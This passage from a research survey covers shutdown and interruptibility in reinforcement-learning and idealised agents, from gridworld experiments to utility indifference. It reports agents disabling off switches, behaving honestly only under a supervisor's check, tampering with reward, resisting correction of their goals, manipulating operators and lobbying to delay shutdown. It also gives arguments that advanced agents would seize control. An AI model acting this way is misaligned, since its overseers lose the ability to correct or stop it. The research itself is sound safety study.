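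With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and the group may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the final policy be optimal. Their dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions:

1. The agents still try every action in every state infinitely often as θ rises to 1.
2. Given the current Q-values, state and actions, the probability of each possible update to the Q-values does not depend on θ.

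Joint-action learners, which observe everyone's actions and keep an entry for each combination, meet both conditions if they explore enough and use a rule such as Q-learning. Independent learners, which record only their own actions, do not. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions, which occur with probability θ, force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent already prefers 1 and picks at random with probability ε. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). If ε = 0.2, this probability is 10% without interruptions and 5% at θ = 0.5. The first agent cannot observe that an interruption forced the second agent to play 1, so it learns a lower value for 0.

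El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed signaling every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and discarding all observations from those steps. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience can itself introduce bias. For example, if people interrupt an agent only when it reaches a particular state, deleting those steps makes the state look unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoided this bias by assuming that an interruption does not depend on where the agent's action leads.

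If people interrupt each of ten agents independently on 10% of steps, discarding every step with an interruption leaves only about 35% of the steps. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, thought the rule seemed overly strong and suggested experiments. The guarantee covers individual updates, not the final outcome. Interruptions still make some situations more common than others, so they can influence which stable pattern of behaviour a group settles into when several are possible.

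### Moving the agent into a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) left the learning algorithm unchanged and changed what the agent perceives. When someone presses the button, the robot's body stops and a person can steer it by remote control. Meanwhile, software feeds the agent data from a simulation of the same task, where it keeps working and earning reward. The agent detects no loss of reward, so it has no reason to avoid the button.

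If the person has moved the robot, the agent loses reward after it returns from the simulation, while it finds its way back to work, and it might learn to prevent this by disabling the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore ran two copies of the agent for a while. One controlled the robot with a frozen policy until it reached a state with the highest reward the agent had ever received. The other kept learning in the simulation until then and then took over the robot.

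They tested this on a grid where a Q-learning agent earned 10 points for each step in a task cell and −1 for each step elsewhere. Without interruptions, it scored 9,967 over 1,000 steps. When a simulated person interrupted it with an ordinary button during training, the agent learned to disable the button before starting work, and scored 9,945. With the simulation, it left the button alone and again scored 9,967. That score includes reward for imaginary work during the 263 steps the agent spent away from the task, and counting those steps at −1 gives a real score of about 7,070. In another layout, without the two-copy return and with no penalty for steps outside the task cell, the agent disabled the button every time.

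A Q-learning agent disabled an ordinary button despite what Orseau and Armstrong had proved, probably because its movements under remote control were events in its environment. Their proof requires the agent to record forced movements as its own actions.

Riedl and Harrison had no proof that their method always works. It needs a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from reality, and the agent must be unable to inspect the code that switches between the two. Armstrong's objection to planting false beliefs in a powerful system also applies.

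### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included interruption in a set of small test environments. An agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses a tile that stops the agent with probability 0.5 and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the tile by stepping on a button, but this detour takes 12 steps. The detour always earns 38 points, while the direct route earns 42 or −100, for an average of −29.

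An agent that maximises reward will press the button. Leike and colleagues measured safety with a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counts only episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores 42 on this measure and the detour scores 38.

Two agents each trained for a million steps. A2C, which learns from the policy it is currently following, learned to press the button. As Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted, Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not. But this result required changing Rainbow's code to record the move the tile imposed when it stopped the agent, rather than the move the agent had chosen. Otherwise, Rainbow would have learned that its chosen move often fails on that tile.

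*Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on human feedback. In 100 trials, the agent never learned to press the button that disables the interruption. The method relies on the person recognising what the button does and never favouring a clip in which the agent presses it.

### When something modifies the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt generalised the problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Their modified-action MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent an interruption, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

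An agent can avoid such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. Or it can shape its policy so that nothing triggers the modification in the first place, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. In an ordinary MDP, the usual learning objectives all lead to the same optimal policies. Once something modifies the agent's actions, they come apart:

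| Objective | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total reward | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Assume the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Assume the policy's own next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Use the next action that occurs | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

P_A does not appear in the equations that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa solve, so the solutions are the optimal policies of the MDP without modifications. Langlois and Everitt proved that both algorithms converge to these solutions if they keep visiting every combination of state and action. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future modifications but not for a modification to its present action. Its equations sometimes have no solution, but when one exists, the algorithm converges under similar conditions.

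Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and keep those that earn more reward, so they respond to anything that affects the total. Langlois and Everitt showed a consequence of this in an environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and can either complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. If the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. 10% of the time, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

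Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in simulation, so the supervisor kept catching them and their average score was −2.6. Empirical Sarsa also exploited the flaw in both places but chose the simulation, and averaged 0.6. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7. Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt wrote that the lowest-scoring agents were arguably the best ones to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

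In a version of the off-switch gridworld, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. The difference comes from the objective each algorithm solves. Leike and colleagues had earlier attributed it to whether an algorithm learns from the policy it is following (on-policy) or can learn about a different one (off-policy), but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

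An agent that ignores modifications to its actions can also ignore harmful ones. In another gridworld, a flask of whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. A designer can sometimes get an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by recording the whisky's effect as a change in the environment and the interruption as a change in the agent's action, but the designer has to know which modifications to record in which way.

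### Agents that foresee an interruption

These results are mainly about how an agent learns from interruptions that have already happened. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility* (2017), objected that this misses the harder case, an agent that works out in advance that it must keep running to achieve its goal. Before anyone had stopped it, an agent with a map of the off-switch gridworld could calculate that the button route earns 38 and the direct route averages −29. He added that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to preserve that code.

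The objection does not apply to every planner. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that plans as though it will always carry out its own choices. This assumption is false if people interrupt the agent, and a planner that accurately predicts their interventions will not make it. Safety then depends on keeping this error in the agent's model, which becomes harder as the model improves.

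An Alignment Forum summary, also titled *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, applied the term "corrigible" to agents that ignore modifications. These agents are corrigible only in the narrow sense that they have no incentive to resist an override. Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, they have no reason to keep the off switch working.

Permanent shutdown also fits the original theorem poorly, because the proof for Q-learning requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state, and an agent that has shut down for good cannot leave that state. Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case of scheduled interruptions. A robot that shuts down every night at 2 a.m. should prepare for the interruption, for example by putting down what it is carrying, rather than act as if it will never come.

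### Language-model agents

Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 has used the gridworld and the word "interruptible" more than the theorems. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) measures how well models answer when someone cuts their reasoning short, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents whose users change the task midway. Neither paper studies an incentive to avoid being stopped. The theorems are also hard to apply to language models, because developers generally train them with policy-gradient methods, a form of the policy search that Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about.

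Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models text versions of the gridworlds without explaining the goal or the rules. The highest possible safety score on the interruption task was about 40. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −46, GPT-5-mini −18, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 30 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking 41. The low scores are weak evidence of resistance to shutdown, since an agent that presses the button and walks to the goal earns 38. Episodes were capped at 50 steps, so a score of −46 means the model hardly ever reached the goal. The best score is also misleading, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded when it was stopped that it had collected the item.

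In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) described the layout and mechanics to the models but did not mention safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently took the 12-step route that crosses the button. Gallego then added a warning whenever the model stepped on the button and had it write rules for itself between rounds. Within three rounds of three episodes, it switched to the 8-step route, which avoids the button. Gemini 3 Flash gave mixed results with and without warnings. One resulting rule was to avoid the button as a "dangerous hazard", so the model had learned to avoid a particular tile rather than to accept interruption. The warnings also require someone to know in advance which action disables the switch.

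*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes an engineering approach, advising developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. It also recommends intermediate steps between slowing an agent down and terminating it, and makes whoever controls the environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary.

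## Idealised universal agents and shutdown, 2016 to 2022

Q-learning and Sarsa learn about interruptions only by being interrupted. An idealised universal agent, by contrast, draws every conclusion its evidence supports, including what a switch does and who controls it. No computer can run this agent, but researchers study it because a lack of intelligence cannot explain its bad behaviour. From 2016, Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University proved theorems about how such an agent would treat its own termination. Some members of the group also worked on Wängberg's analysis of the off-switch game.

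### AIXI

Hutter's ideal agent is called AIXI. In each cycle, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It assumes that its surroundings follow some computable rule, does not know which, and considers them all. A possible world ν (nu) starts with the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A world that takes 10 bits to describe therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. After every observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and it then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all the worlds by weight. Unlike an agent in an MDP, it can take its whole history into account, so the theory covers worlds in which no situation ever recurs. The price is that no program can compute K or run every possible world.

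Hutter saw in 2005 that AIXI might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, as Hibbard noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A software demo, *AIXIjs* (2017), illustrates a simpler version of this problem. One tile in a gridworld lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10^16, more than it could earn without tampering. Researchers call this wireheading, which means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task it is supposed to measure.

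### Death and the reward scale

Some of the programs that AIXI considers compute forever without producing another observation, and no general method can identify and exclude them all. The probabilities that AIXI gives to all possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. On this interpretation, if the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent assigns a 3% chance to receiving no further observations and so taking no further actions.

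They proved that a reward-maximising agent values death in this sense exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of 0. The value is 0 because a dead agent receives no more rewards, so no designer has to choose it.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.5 at every step. Living forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living forever worth −5 but leaves death at 0, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as it can. In a world without death, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 10 and leave their order unchanged. Here the order can change because the subtraction doesn't apply after death. If the designer instead models death as an ordinary state whose reward shifts along with the others, death is worth −10 and the agent prefers to live.

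Martin and colleagues proved two results for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death when another action has positive value. If rewards are negative, it always takes an action that leads to certain immediate death when one exists.

AIXI has to learn its environment, and it can learn about death only from surviving. Suppose two worlds are equally likely at first and identical except that one kills the agent with probability 10% at every step. An agent that survives 20 steps gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, and no later observation can raise that probability, because the agent doesn't observe its own death. In the limit, AIXI's estimate of the risk on the course it is following goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. It can still believe that other actions would be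 fatal, because an agent that never jumps off a cliff, for example, never gathers evidence that the jump is safe.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that if an off switch stays untouched, AIXI would gradually stop expecting anyone to use it, and so would have less reason to guard against its use. But this safety would depend on a false belief, and Armstrong had already rejected false beliefs as a safeguard.

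Martin and colleagues suggested using negative rewards to make an agent prefer to end itself, so that it would do so once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They conceded that such an agent would pose its own dangers, and that computable agents might behave differently. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, credits them as forerunners of the idea of an AI that seeks its own shutdown.

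### Agents that can rewrite themselves

AIXI is defined as an agent separate from the world, whose actions cannot change the agent itself, but a physical robot could plug itself into a terminal and edit its own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled this by giving every action two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent uses next.

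Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Whether it does so depends on two choices in how it values the future. It can judge future events by its present utility function or by the one it will have then, and it can predict its future actions from its present policy or from the one it will have after the change.

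Suppose the program earns 0.5 per step on average with its original goal, and would earn only 0.1 by the original measure after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows:

| Agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
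| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved results about self-modification in three kinds of agent. It is always optimal for the hedonistic agent to change its utility function to the constant 1. At worst, the resulting agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its permanent satisfaction, and people might find it hard to stop, although it might instead not care about shutdown at all. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself because it doesn't foresee their effects, so it may damage itself by accident. If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches.

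The theorem makes Omohundro's argument for goal preservation more precise. An agent protects its goals if it foresees what a change would do and judges the result by its current goals. A designer who wants a reliable agent would choose the realistic agent, but that agent also resists correction. It will try to stop its designers from fixing any mistake in its original utility function. An agent that is supposed to refine its goals as it learns will prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning.

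By the same reasoning, the ignorant agent would have no motive to stop its designers. Like Orseau and Armstrong's planner, it complies only while its model of itself is wrong.

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. A realistic chess program would not replace its goal, but it might still hack the chessboard program to report a win. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter proposed that the agent treat rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. They also proposed constraining its actions to remove the incentive to tamper with that evidence. They later analysed reward tampering with causal diagrams.

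### A sealed room and short episodes

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to remove an agent's motive for seeking power by making power useless to it. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer without a network connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the episode are final.

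In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions. The probability of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from the episode, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues proved that this probability falls to zero and that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Their proofs assume that the agent gives some prior probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. This requires a set of hypotheses so large that the algorithm is impossible to run in practice.

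The room alone is not enough to make the agent safe. The agent might suspect that its reward is the number in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. The agent could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later tampers with the memory.

Cohen and colleagues dealt with this through the prior, which multiplies a hypothesis's weight by b^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses to predict what happens within an episode and b is a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis that tracks only the room can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends, after which memory carries no penalty. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode as well. If that takes ten extra cells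 and b is 0.5, the hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have.

They call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have influenced. They prove that, as b approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent always plans with a benign hypothesis from some episode onwards. Besides the assumption about the prior, the theorem requires that nobody has tampered with the computer and that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign needs more memory than the true world-model. To support the last assumption, they found that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This is weak evidence, because those agents were playing small games, not modelling a room and everything outside it.

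Their result is an exception to instrumental convergence, at least in the limit. For the early episodes, they argued only informally that, long before the agent knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

This agent loses nothing if it is shut down between episodes, because it assigns no value to later ones. But if the operator ends an episode early by leaving after four of ten steps, the agent loses up to 6 points, so it has a reason to keep the door closed. Cohen and colleagues accepted that the agent might seek power inside the room, and considered whether it might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. They replied that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works only if the operator recognises the threat, however, and they acknowledged that the agent could use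 the operator as an unknowing accomplice.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gave up the sealed room and made the agent cautious. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy

π = argmax over π of (the minimum of V(π, ν) over the worlds ν it has kept),

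where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in world ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In other words, it chooses the policy whose worst result among the plausible worlds is best.

Take an agent with three hypotheses and two plans:

| Plan | World A (70%) | World B (25%) | World C (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Novel | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser picks the novel plan, which is worth 0.83 on average, compared with 0.57 for the familiar plan. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B and also picks the novel plan, whose worst result across those two is 0.8. With β = 0.96, it must also consider C, and it picks the familiar plan.

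An agent this cautious may never learn anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, who acts in its place. At each step, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

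Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The designers need not be able to describe or even recognise E, as long as a computation within certain limits could detect it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, other than through an action the mentor chose, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world. The number c compares that probability with the prior probability of a second world, which is identical until E happens and then pays nothing forever. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can separate the two worlds. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second world on its list, where any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

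The guarantee covers disabling an off switch only if nobody has ever disabled it before. It would lapse as soon as the mentor disconnected the switch for maintenance, and it does not cover resistance by methods that have precedents, such as arguing with the operator.

The guarantee also requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1/10 and c is 1/1,000, then 99% confidence requires β = 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter noted that a long period of mentor-led experience could make w large. It would not change c, because predictions are the same in both worlds until E happens. Under AIXI's weighting, an event that adds 100 bits to the description of the world has a c of about 2^−100, so the required β is almost exactly 1.

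Despite its pessimism, the agent can do more than imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter gave an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever β is. They expected the agent to outperform human mentors at harder tasks too, but had only informal arguments for this.

### Whether advanced agents would seize their reward

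Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the danger addressed by the 2019 and 2020 designs would arise for advanced agents more generally. In their main example, a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can form two hypotheses about its goal. The first is that its reward is the number on the box, and the second is that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. It would receive a reward of 1, which supports the second hypothesis.

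The argument rests on six assumptions, here in paraphrase:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the signal itself.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap according to both of them.
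5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action available.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it can win.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tampers with its reward, and the last two to one that succeeds. Once the agent controls the reward signal, it can still raise the probability of keeping control by removing anyone who might interfere, including anyone who could switch it off. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers concluded that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

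The most important objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward. Training uses reward to adjust the agent's behaviour, but the resulting agent may care about something else. Someone playing a video game may watch the score to learn what counts as success and still not want points from cheating. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen replied to critics that an agent which keeps refining its idea of success from the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, is seeking reward for the purposes of the argument, whatever its deeper motive. This answers the objection for agents that learn their goals in that way, but it does not establish that training produces such agents. An agent whose goals became fixed during training could understand exactly where its reward comes from and have no interest in it.

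The group's earlier work gives reason to question the third assumption, since the memory penalty in the sealed-room design was meant to build in such a bias. The fifth depends on what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* observes that the assumption fails for a system with a few restricted actions, though internet access would give the system many more.

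Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reviewed five possible remedies and had concerns about each. Two were myopia, which was used in the sealed room, and risk aversion, which the pessimistic agent has in one form. The other three were imitating people, inverse reinforcement learning and quantilization, in which an agent picks at random among the better actions that a trusted policy might take instead of looking for the best one.

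There is still little evidence of wireheading in real systems. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that researchers had discussed it at length in theory but rarely demonstrated it. Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in what its reward measures without tampering with the measurement, is better documented.

### From ideal agents to real ones

The parts of this research that apply most easily to other agents need neither unlimited computing power nor a universal prior. Any learner whose rewards stop at shutdown values shutdown at 0, so adding a constant to its rewards can change whether it avoids the switch, as in the example of the chess robot with a reward of −1 per day. The distinction between present and future utility functions also applies to any planner that can predict changes to itself.

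The guarantees are harder to transfer. They assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, the kind of assumption Carey had criticised in the off-switch game. The sealed-room theorem and the performance results also describe what happens eventually, but not when. A practical system would have to replace exact Bayesian reasoning with an approximation, and nobody has proved that the guarantees would still hold. Cohen and his co-authors presented both designs as models for later, workable algorithms.

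After the 2022 paper, Cohen joined Russell at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher. He, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell wrote in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They argued that safety tests on such an agent would be dangerous or uninformative, because an agent able to escape human control might recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

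Later that year, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell returned to the pessimistic agent's rule of never doing what its mentor would not do. Developers of language models use a looser version, which penalises a model during reinforcement learning for straying from a base model that imitates people. The four researchers showed that this can fail even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, such an imitator must give some probability to simple behaviours that no person would choose, and the trained model can adopt one of them at a small penalty. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of only about 20 bits, however long it goes on earning reward. They proposed using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, from a mentor like the one in the 2020 work.

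## Utility indifference and Holtman's proofs, 2017 to 2021

An agent like AIXI loses all its future reward when it shuts down for good. Utility indifference compensates the agent for that loss. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down is worth 2, and the chance of a button press is one half. The agent expects 6, so it would give up as much as 4 to prevent the press. Utility indifference adds the difference, 10 − 2 = 8, to the value of shutting down after a press. Shutting down is then worth the same as carrying on, so the agent gains nothing by changing the odds of a press.

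In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, the correction depends on the action a that the agent takes before anyone can press the button:

correction = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

Here N is the normal utility function, S is the shutdown function, and the vertical bar means "given". If p is the chance of a press, the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p) × E[N | no press, a] + p × (E[S | press, a] + correction) = E[N | no press, a].

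The right-hand side explains two of the failures found in 2015. It no longer contains S, so the agent is indifferent to how well a shutdown would go. Suppose that maintaining the shutdown mechanism lowers the total by 1, and that neglecting it would make shutdown worth −50. If the agent neglects the mechanism, the correction grows to 60 and brings the total back to 10. Maintaining it gives a total of 9, so the agent neglects it.

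The condition "given no press" is what rewards managing the news, as with the mechanical arm that presses the button after tails.

### Intervening on the button

Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, described a version that avoids both faults, and then showed what was wrong with it. In this version, a random event has three possible outcomes. In one very unlikely outcome, a hidden mechanism holds the button up even if someone pushes it. In another, equally unlikely, a mechanism pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise, neither mechanism acts. The agent's utility counts only the two unlikely outcomes, in which pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either.

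Up to a constant factor, the agent maximises

q × E[N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[S | do(press)],

where q is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the button's position from outside and leaves everything that happened earlier as it was. With the arm in place, learning that nobody pressed the button reveals that the coin landed heads. Holding the button up by intervention reveals nothing about the coin, so the expected value stays at 5 and the arm is useless.

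S also remains in the formula. With q = 1/2, maintaining the shutdown mechanism is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5, and neglecting it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20. Carey and Everitt (2023) call this design causal indifference in *Human Control*. They proved that an agent with this design avoids creating sub-agents that ignore shutdown orders. The proof assumes that some obedient policy exists and that the agent's objective already leads it to keep the human well informed and to make shutdown safe.

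Taylor's first problem is that the agent would accept bad bets. In the only cases it cares about, a mechanism decides the button's position, so the agent treats a person's wish to press the button as unrelated to whether the button goes down. Anyone with ordinary beliefs could win bets against it. The second problem, which Yudkowsky had pointed out, is more dangerous. If people push the button and it fails to go down, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent gives this situation a lot of weight, so it has a reason to prepare for it, for example by manipulating people in advance so that they don't use such means.

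A related proposal, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. When the agent chooses an action, it treats the chance that people press the button as fixed, but that chance must match the one its actions produce. In one example, the agent can shut down immediately or make 10 paperclips, and making paperclips leads people to press the button. Shutting down is worth 10 if they press it and 0 if they do not, while making paperclips is worth 0 if they press it and 10 if they do not. The only consistent solution is to choose each action with probability one half. The agent then shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when somebody does, so it always earns 0.

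Indifference to the button also does not stop an agent from misleading the person who presses it. Carey and Everitt gave an example in which the agent earns a small bonus for manipulating its operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown. Under both the 2015 version of utility indifference and Taylor's version, the agent chooses to manipulate the operator and leaves them worse off than a shutdown would.

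### Indifference in reward-based agents

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) adapted indifference to agents that act over many steps. Its example is a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and judging this by appearance is correct two times in three. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for identification. A human checks for mistakes 1% of the time, and the robot also loses 1 point if the check finds one. Serving a drink earns 1 point if the customer has a wristband and loses 1 point otherwise.

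A robot earns about 0.50 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. The wristband resembles a shutdown button because it determines which behaviour earns reward and the robot can influence it.

One remedy is to base the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot cannot influence that hypothetical outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke noted that this doesn't suit cases where people want real control, since the agent would respond to a hypothetical signal instead of the one they give.

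They also showed how to make an agent act as if an event were impossible without giving it a false belief. The designer gives the agent the same fixed reward c whenever the event Z happens. The agent's expected reward is then

P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z],

where R is its ordinary reward. If the agent cannot influence the probability of Z, its choices affect only the last term, so it plans as if Z will not happen. The condition matters, because an agent that can influence Z may prefer the fixed reward, or may try to avoid it.

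Armstrong and O'Rourke used a corrective reward to handle a change of goals at a set time. When the change happens, the agent receives the most it could still have expected under the old reward, minus what it expects to earn under the new one. They proved that the agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new reward afterwards. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and then serves everyone who has one.

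Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledged that this correction is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the correction. But this can also give the agent a small incentive to cause a button press. If the agent with values of 10 and 2 subtracted only 99% of the 2, shutting down would be worth 10.02, slightly more than the 10 it would expect from continuing.

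### A car factory with a stop button

In a paper first released in 2019 and revised in 2020, Holtman kept the corrective reward and used it in a more detailed model. In the paper's example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, with a discount factor of 0.9. In each step, it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars. A petrol car earns 2 before people press a stop button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

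The agent can also build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining effort on lobbying, which moves the button press earlier or later. In most of the simulations, one lobbying action moves it by 0.6 steps. Delaying the press by one step replaces 10 points of electric cars with 20 points of petrol cars. Before discounting, a lobbying action loses the agent 2 points and gains it about 6. The uncorrected agent lobbies for a delay, and when its lobbying is strong enough, the button is never pressed.

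If electric cars earned 2 after the press, the two kinds of production would be worth the same and the agent would not lobby. But the designer would have to choose this number before starting the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby to influence their choice. Holtman therefore had the agent itself calculate the balance at the moment of the press.

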